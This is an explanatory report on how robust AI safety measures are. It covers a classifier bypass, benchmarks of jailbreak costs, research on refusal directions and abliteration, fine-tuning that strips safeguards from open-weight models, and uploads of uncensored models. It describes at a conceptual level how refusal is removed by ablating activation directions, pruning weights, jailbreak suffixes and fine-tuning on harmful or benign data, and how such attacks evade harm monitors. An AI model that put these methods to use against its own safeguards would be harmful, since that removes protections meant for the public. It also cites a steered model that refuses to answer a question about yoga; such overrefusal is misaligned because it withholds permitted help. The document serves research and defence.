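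But a government order, not the bypass itself, took the service down, and it went down for everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Neither had much to do with how well the classifiers worked. The government also had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily other people could find the method. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first measure.

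Those tests are the best evidence for the other reading, that the classifiers were one layer among several and the bypass did not seriously weaken the safeguards as a whole. Anthropic's September decision to let every Fable 5.1 user look for vulnerabilities also supports this reading, because that was most of what the bypass had unlocked. The company would probably not have allowed it if it believed the June outputs were dangerous, although it still uses the classifiers to restrict exploit writing.

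The comparison with weaker models shows that the outputs in the report gave an attacker little that was new, but it can't show how much further a more determined person could have gone with the same approach. Anthropic says that nothing unique to its strongest models came out, but it had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market.

Anthropic gave no numbers for its other claim, that extra layers of defense remained. Those layers include refusal training and later analysis of misuse patterns. The removal test requires knowing how often they stop a serious attack that the classifiers have missed, and Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't include that figure. One layer has also become weaker for some customers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's policy was to keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Since September, eligible business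 customers have been able to use the model with no data retention. This exemption lasts until a new monitoring system, which stores the data with the customer, is ready. Until then, Anthropic has less to review if a classifier misses something.

On this evidence, the classifiers were a single point of failure for Fable 5's availability, because a government was prepared to act on one report. The episode does not show whether they were also a single point of failure in preventing serious cyberattacks, because no such attack using the model is known. The design gives some reason for concern, since someone who disabled the cyber classifiers entirely would have something close to Mythos 5, except for what the remaining layers could stop.

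### How much effort does it take to break the safeguards?

No developer claims that its classifiers are unbreakable, so it is more useful to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests of the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak, around 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

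The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then, so the fortyfold difference amounts to a longer delay for attackers. That delay has some value. The institute describes a buffer period in which defenders can use a new capability and strengthen other protections before that capability becomes cheap and widely available to criminals.

The gain was uneven across subjects. Biological misuse was among the best defended, and the same model was often much easier to break on other subjects, partly because an extra classifier may cover only one kind of harm. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute attributes the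 differences mainly to how much effort each company put into building and testing its defenses.

By July 2026 the gap between companies was very wide. The nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that automatically combines elements of known jailbreaks, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and worked out what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks.

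Finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the domains tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

These prices assume an attacker who runs the toolkit with little further effort. FAR.AI says that a skilled person who learns from each attempt could probably find many more ways in, and that for some models such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. It tested a representative set of attacks, not every known one, and held some back. An expert might therefore spend less than $14,000, which is already a small sum for a government or a criminal group. The low prices are more informative, because an attack that worked for $58 proves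 that the safeguards can be broken for that amount.

Testers also define "universal" differently. Anthropic's public contest required detailed answers to all eight questions, so a jailbreak that got answers to seven could fail there and still meet FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold. The UK institute looks for answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Two companies that report no universal jailbreak may therefore have passed quite different tests.

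FAR.AI concludes that every weakness it found has a known defense already in use at another company, and it has proposed those defenses as a minimum standard. Until developers that lack these defenses adopt them, an attacker refused by one model can try another. Anthropic found it reassuring that eight weaker models could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. But this also means that no classifier on Fable 5 could have kept the demonstration from someone willing to use another model.

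## Does refusal depend on one direction inside the model?

Someone who runs a downloaded model without classifiers faces only its trained refusal. Since 2024, researchers have found that one simple change to the activations turns off most refusal in many open-weight models. Removing refusal would ruin a model if training had tied it closely to everything else the model knows, but in these models it is much easier to separate.

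### Points, directions and ablation

A model's activations at any one step form a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. A real model uses thousands, too many to picture, but the geometry works the same way.

Suppose a model represented each request with only two numbers. Harmful requests average (7, 4), and harmless ones average (1, 4). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (6, 0), which is the direction. The second number might reflect something unrelated, such as the language of the request, and it cancels out because its average is the same in both groups.

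Ablating the direction means removing the part of every activation that lies along it. A harmful request at (8, 5) becomes (0, 5), and a harmless one at (1, 3) becomes (0, 3). The second number stays the same, but the rest of the model can no longer use the first to tell the two requests apart. Adding the direction instead moves the harmless request from (1, 3) to (7, 3), where harmful requests usually are.

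### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They then tested whether refusal in each model requires the direction and whether the direction alone is enough to cause refusal.

In the first test, the researchers gave the models 100 harmful requests. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, the models refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. The researchers scored each answer twice, once by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a classifier that judged whether the content was harmful. The second score matters because a model could stop apologizing but produce nonsense.

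In the second test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by changing the weights, and used the resulting models in their system-prompt comparison. For a model with 70 billion weights, the change cost less than $5 in computing and needed no examples of harmful answers.

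People who can't edit a model's weights might also be able to exploit the refusal direction. The researchers studied a jailbreak that adds odd-looking text to the end of a request to a small Qwen model. It suppressed the refusal direction so strongly that harmful requests looked much like harmless ones inside the model. They tested only one such text on one model, but the result suggests that jailbreaks and edits to the weights can exploit the same weakness.

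### What else changes when the direction goes

The altered models kept most of their abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by between -1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects close to those that models refuse.

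Standard tests can miss other changes caused by removing a refusal direction, a process commonly called abliteration. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared altered and unaltered models from two families on decisions that gave them nothing to refuse, and the unaltered models refused none of 10,800. In both families, the alteration changed how optimistic the decisions were and how much the models wrote to justify them, and it reduced their expressions of uncertainty. Stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so the altered models were not simply speaking more freely.

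A model that stops refusing may still not fully comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components. Removing one group of these components at a late stage of the computation cut outright refusals from 100% to 75%. In another 15% of cases the model deflected, for example by changing the subject, and often it discussed the law or the risks without giving the harmful content. A test that treats any response without an apology as compliance would therefore overstate the damage.

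### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for reasons besides danger, such as when a user asks them to describe their childhood, transcribe a recording they can't hear, or answer a question that leaves out essential facts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction covers all kinds of refusal, and calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds. These included refusals of requests for hate speech, of requests for help with crimes, and of harmless requests that look dangerous.

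Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of request typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly the same, at 0.92, while some pairs from different groups were close to right angles. Recalculating a direction from other requests of the same kind gave similarities above 0.95, so the differences between kinds are not just noise.

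Joad and colleagues then removed a single direction derived from safety refusals and counted the refusals that remained.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Harmful requests from another test set | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Leaves out needed information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
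| Has no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Asks for something the model can't do | 45% | 38% | 28% |

The researchers chose requests that Gemma refused, so only the Gemma column is a before-and-after comparison. Removing the direction ended most of Gemma's safety refusals but left a third to nearly half of its refusals for other reasons. This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. But most of the surviving refusals, such as declining to transcribe a recording, protect nobody, and a model that helps with crimes has lost the refusals that mattered. The main exception is the 43% in the Llama column.

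The outcome also depended heavily on how the researchers estimated the direction. In Gemma, removing a direction calculated from one of the 11 kinds turned at most 14% of refusals into answers across a mixed set of requests. According to the main text, removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds raised this to between 70% and 87%, depending on the model. According to the appendix, however, those figures are for the best of several single directions, and the sampling method described in the main text averaged only 35% to 46%. In Qwen 7B, five runs of that method on different samples ranged from 17% to 64%. A failed attempt to remove refusal may therefore mean only that the estimate was poor, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model resists this attack.

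### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by trial and correction instead of taking the difference between averages. A direction had to raise refusals when added and end them when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. The directions they found had smaller side effects, with TruthfulQA scores dropping about 40% less on average than with the difference between averages.

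They also found sets of such directions. Mixing two directions at right angles in any positive proportions produces the directions in the wedge between them, and mixing three or more produces a cone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions in which the directions controlled refusal. Cones with more dimensions were less reliable, since more of the directions sampled from them had little effect. Bigger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

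When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction from a model's activations, the presence of a second direction at right angles to it weakened later in the computation. Removing the first direction leaves the second unchanged at the point of removal, but the model then recombines its activations in ways that are not simple addition. The researchers therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either leaves the other's presence unchanged throughout the model.

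Several directions closely met that standard and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together disabled refusal more often than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original difference between averages. The researchers take this as evidence of separate mechanisms. They note that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. They also say they can't rule out other regions that control refusal.

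### Why several directions can share one control

These results correct the claim that refusal lies along a single direction, but they don't show that refusal is robust. Having several refusal directions protects a model only if refusal survives the removal of any one of them. If removing any one disables refusal, each direction is a single point of failure, and an attacker has more of them to choose from. Within Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, removing a single well-chosen direction was often enough to disable refusal.

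The weaker, independent directions look more like partial backups, since removing more of them did more damage. Joad and colleagues also cite Prakash and colleagues' 2026 study of "hydra" features, which stay dormant until something suppresses earlier refusal features. A model with many of these features might be harder to alter, but someone who has its weights can keep trying.

When Joad and colleagues added directions instead of removing them, the 11 directions had almost the same effect. At full strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers describe this as one shared control knob. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect in Qwen. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, when the researchers added the direction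 for requests that treat the model as a person and asked Gemma how to steal from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal.

Simple geometry helps explain why nearly any refusal direction works when added, while a badly estimated one may do little when removed. Suppose another refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the safety direction. Pushing an activation 10 units along the other direction also moves it 5 units along the safety direction, so a hard enough push along either can trigger refusal. But if a harmful request lies 8 units along the safety direction, removing the other direction still leaves 6 of those units.

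Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with it. About three quarters of the features that appeared on at least one list appeared on all 11. The different directions therefore seem to combine mostly the same features in different proportions, along with a smaller number of specialized features that shape the wording.

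Training may explain why refusal is concentrated in so few directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights. Developers usually teach refusal with answers that nearly all begin the same way, such as "I'm sorry". Each example pushes the activations towards producing the answer's first word, so if the opening never varies, most of the pushes are in the same direction.

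Labunets measures the spread by stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation. For the opening words, stable rank is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 8 if eight openings are equally common. Inside the model, the activation changes associated with 60 refused requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, although the model's activations have 2,048 dimensions.

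### Recognizing harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues named their "refusal direction" for its effect, and acknowledged that it might instead represent harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent these two concepts separately. When they pushed activations along a harmfulness direction, models began to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without reversing their judgment of whether the request was harmful. The researchers also found that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

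If a model still represents harm internally after its refusal is removed, a developer could monitor that representation and block a harmful answer even when the model doesn't refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites some support for this, a study by Llorente-Saguer that recovered a harm direction in models whose refusal direction had been removed, although the result varied with the method of averaging activations.

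The paper found that, across 15 models, monitors of this kind detected harmful requests no better than the models' own refusals did at the same rate of false alarms. A monitor could still help as a second safeguard, since it would only need to catch some of the requests that refusal misses. But another study the paper cites, by Ball and colleagues, found that effective jailbreaks also suppress the harmfulness signal, so one attack could defeat both safeguards. And anyone running a downloaded copy of a model can leave out the monitor, just as they can leave out a classifier.

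### Which findings hold for newer models?

Much of the evidence comes from older, fairly small models. Arditi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and warned that their findings might not extend to larger or proprietary ones. Joad and colleagues published in 2026, but their three models date from the same period and have 7 to 9 billion weights. They make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, in which the directions might be more clearly distinct.

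Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which could give them a second chance to notice that a request is harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four of them by a similar method. Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four. So reasoning did not protect them completely, but the increase does not show that they stopped refusing altogether.

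Removing one direction still suppressed refusal in OLMo 2 1B, the 2025 model that Labunets studied. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, also from 2025, are less clear. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely activations lined up with the refusal direction when models faced questions about dangerous subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, the alignment rose steadily with how often the model refused the question. In Qwen3-8B, it stayed close to zero and was noisy. Qwen3-8B refused much less often, which left only 67 refused questions to study, so the researchers treat its result as suggestive. Newer models may organize refusal differently, or there may have been too little refusal to measure.

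Many of the largest open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied were all dense, meaning that the whole network processes every piece of text. Results from dense models don't establish whether refusal in a mixture-of-experts model also depends on one direction, since different experts might contribute to refusal on different subjects.

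The leading closed models are even harder for outsiders to judge, because measuring a refusal direction requires access to the model's activations. Their developers could run the tests and publish the results, though whether refusal depends on one direction would matter mainly if someone stole the weights.

### Training that spreads refusal across the model

If short, uniform refusals make the direction easy to remove, longer and more varied ones might make it harder. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on refusals with three parts: a neutral introduction to the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical reason for it. They mixed 4,289 of these refusals with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful. They then tried to remove refusal from both the original and the retrained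 models, and measured the effect with 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusals left, original training | Refusals left, reasoned refusals | Change in knowledge score on removal, original | Change in knowledge score on removal, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | -0.7 | -4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | -1.6 | -0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | -1.3 | -5.2 |

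Before any removal, all six versions refused at least 93% of the questions. After it, the original models lost most of their refusals, while the retrained ones lost less than a tenth. Retraining lowered scores on the knowledge test by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. The attack did more harm to two of the three retrained models than to the originals, and it left some of the retrained models' answers incoherent, about 11% for Llama-2. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. This helps the defense, because the attacker ends up with a worse model.

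The test was reasonably demanding because the researchers tried every candidate direction that the averages produced and reported the one that reduced refusals most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent. But they removed only one direction at a time. Wollschläger and colleagues had already shown three months earlier that averages don't always find the best direction and that several directions can work better than one. The 91% to 97% figures therefore show that the training defeats one known attack on three small models, not that refusal has become inseparable from the rest of the model.

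Labunets later tested a related idea by varying only the openings of refusals. Labunets fine-tuned the small OLMo model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. Among versions that refused at similar rates, those trained with more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when one direction was removed. This supports the explanation that repetitive refusals make a model fragile, although refusing harmless chemistry questions is only a stand-in for real safety training. Labunets did not study removing several directions and called varied refusals alone "unlikely a complete defense".

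*HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to link its harmfulness direction to its refusal direction, so that recognizing harm more reliably leads to refusing. It reports better safety without a loss of general ability. The method mainly targets jailbreaks, which suppress both signals before the model starts to answer. Linking the signals might help against a text-based attack, but it could also make both signals fail together.

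Someone who can retrain a model could still undo its refusal, even if removing any number of directions could not. Arditi and colleagues argued that their discovery did not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights, because people already knew how to undo refusal by fine-tuning. Their method was simpler than fine-tuning and needed no harmful examples.

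## Does fine-tuning remove the safeguards of open-weight models?

People can fine-tune a model to stop refusing without knowing what happens inside it. In October 2023, a team led by Xiangyu Qi reported that training on a handful of harmful examples could undo a model's refusals at negligible cost. The team also found that harmless training data could weaken refusals, so a company could damage a model's safeguards by accident.

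Fine-tuning can remove safeguards partly because of the order in which a model learns. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns language, facts and skills from text, some of which describes crimes and weapons. Refusal training comes later and is usually much smaller. It teaches the model to withhold some of what it knows but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Someone who wants harmful answers therefore only has to reverse the refusal training, without teaching the model anything new.

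### The first few words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that the habit of refusing is also shallow, because refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. They compared the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, which have had only pretraining, with the chat versions, which were trained to refuse. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat versions opened with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot", about 96% of the time.

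The researchers then started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. Without the phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the most effective phrase, an apology followed by "but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to those of the chat versions. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology.

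To see where refusal training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose the chat version gives a 96% chance that an answer opens with "I" and the base version gives 5%. Counting all other openings as one alternative, the divergence is 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.95), or about 2.7. If the chances for a later word are 60% and 55%, the divergence is only about 0.005. In the real models, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The chat versions had little tendency to stop once a harmful answer was under way. When the researchers supplied the beginning of one, the share of harmful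 results rose from near zero to more than half.

Safety training does little to shape a model's behavior beyond the start of an answer. People who write example answers for training don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When developers instead reward a model for its own safe answers, a model that always refuses at the start never writes enough of a harmful answer to be penalized for it.

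Fine-tuning can quickly undo shallow refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training has the strongest effect on the words to which a model assigns the lowest probability. These are the first words of a compliant answer when a model nearly always opens with "I cannot". The model's predictions therefore changed most at the start of the answer.

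### How much of the model carries refusal?

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights responsible for refusal in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight separately for its importance to refusing harmful requests and to ordinary tasks, then selected the weights that mattered only for refusal. Setting these weights, about 3% of the total, to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from none to over 90%, while average scores on six general tests stayed mostly the same.

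Three percent of a model with 7 billion weights is about 210 million weights, so refusal depends on many weights, even though they are easy to separate from the rest. The 90% figure may overstate the harm because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the few weights that matter protected a model only against minor fine-tuning. They suggest that further training builds new paths around the frozen weights. Anyone with a copy of the model could also unfreeze them.

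### Harmless data and newer models

The 2024 studies used models that are now old. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the harmless-data experiment on eight models from five families, with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions, each trained on about 1,600 ordinary examples. Three of the five datasets contained everyday instructions or programming tasks, and the other two contained school mathematics and medical exam questions.

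For most versions, the researchers used a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. For two models, they also made versions by adjusting every weight. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and counted refusal as weakened if compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Complied before | Versions with weakened refusal | Complied after, in those versions |
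|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3 30B, mixture of experts | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every weight adjusted | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |
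| Qwen3 8B, every weight adjusted | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 41–71% |

Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions. Training on the everyday instructions weakened it most, and training on the mathematics and medical questions mostly didn't weaken it, although the mathematics raised compliance in OLMo 2 by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training on the same model with a different random starting point changed compliance by as much as 26 points. A company that customizes an open-weight model therefore has to test each version, because it can't infer from its data or an earlier run that the refusals have survived.

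These results come from training that nobody designed to remove refusal. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes a method that removes it deliberately, also using only harmless examples. The paper tests the method on 13 open-weight models, from under 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights, and on three closed models. The closed models matter because some developers let customers fine-tune them. Screening customers' training data for harmful content is a natural safeguard, but it doesn't help if the data are harmless.

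Safeguards that fine-tuning damages by accident may be repairable. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the refusal direction from the original model back into the weights of the fine-tuned one. This could help a hospital or a bank that wants to restore its model's refusals, but someone who removed them on purpose would not apply the fix.

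### What the fine-tuned model still recognizes

A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe that scores activations for harmfulness. They fitted the probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's answer.

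In all 138 versions, the probe, applied at the end of the request, distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as well as it had in the original models. This was true even of a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. By this measure, none of the models had lost the distinction.

The result was different just before the answer. Cao and colleagues measured separation as the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. In versions with weakened refusal, the gap shrank to about half its original size and the spread grew by about 30%. Together these changes would leave roughly 40% of the separation, close to the reported median of 38%. Versions that kept their refusals retained 87%. Separation fell further in versions whose compliance had risen more.

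This fits the shallow account, since the damage appears where the model is about to choose its first word. It doesn't prove that the lost separation causes the compliance, because a probe shows what information the activations contain, not what the model does with it. Training also disturbs other information at that position. A probe for request length lost accuracy there too, though it tracked refusal much less closely.

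Companies that host fine-tuned models could use a harmfulness monitor that reads the end of the request, which could keep working after refusal has weakened. A monitor placed just before the answer, with its old threshold, would miss a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened versions. Monitors would probably be less accurate on real traffic, because the probes were less accurate on requests from sources they had not been fitted to.

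### Can the altered model give dangerous help?

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on everyday instructions no longer refused to explain how to rob a bank. The answer counts as compliance, but its advice, to plan the heist and research the bank's security, was too obvious to help a robber. The study also limited answers to 128 tokens, about a paragraph, which is enough to show that a model has started to comply but not that it could supply a workable plan.

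Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined attacker could make them do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers had usually reported how often an open model refuses as released, although such an attacker would alter it first. The researchers therefore altered the models themselves, assuming an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

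They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its abilities on standard tests, including one of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

The effect was substantial on a biology test that asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, so refusals had been hiding the model's ability. But the altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

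The comparison with OpenAI's closed model o3 was less clear-cut than the study's summary suggests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models performed about equally on average. The altered model was usually the most capable of the open-weight models tested, though often by a small margin.

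In cybersecurity, removing refusals didn't help the attacker, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. The extra training improved performance slightly at most. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. The barrier was the altered model's lack of skill, which fine-tuning didn't fix. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

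OpenAI calls a biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study contributed to the decision to release the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published several reasons for caution. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, so a better-equipped attacker might elicit more capability from the model. On the other hand, the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and overstates how far gpt-oss advanced beyond them.

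Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can become dangerous even if each one passes the standard they used, because each may add only a little to what earlier releases made possible. They expected that even small open models could eventually reach the High level.

### More capable open models in 2026

The conclusion about gpt-oss depended heavily on the model's limited skill, and open models have since become much more skilled. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that leading open models now perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It puts the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai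 released in June 2026, level in cyber ability with a closed Anthropic model from February, and describes the model's safeguards and security as "mixed".

Z.ai hesitated to publish its next model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and give only selected security partners access in the meantime.

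Those two weeks don't seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the US center had also assessed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity.

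With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests. In another set, it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April. OpenAI could say in 2025 that a model without refusals was still a poor hacker, but that reassurance does not apply to this model.

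By October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a month is a short time, and when an attacker runs a private copy, investigators may never learn which model was involved. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

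### How common are altered models?

A person who wants a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that in July 2026 the largest public platform for sharing models hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicate that someone has removed their safeguards. The labels cover models altered by fine-tuning as well as by removing a refusal direction.

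The figure shows that altered models are easy to find, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they do. It counts uploads rather than users, may include many versions of the same few originals, and leaves out altered models that don't carry the label. The label also doesn't guarantee quality. One uploader reports that an altered model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, and the makers of another say that it produced working ransomware in their tests. Both claims come from people promoting their own models.

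The platform's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. The policy therefore depends on a model's purpose, and removing refusals doesn't by itself show that somebody built the model for attacks. In early October the platform took down one model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Others by the same uploader stayed up, though users had to accept conditions to access one of them. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and left up others with similar marketing.

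There is a case for allowing some of these models. The developer of one removal tool says that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine" and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models are effective tools for professionals investigating vulnerabilities. Safety researchers need them too. Anthropic used a model without refusal training to write the examples for its classifiers, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse biology questions. But those companies made their own models and kept them private, so their work doesn't show that anyone needs thousands of public copies.

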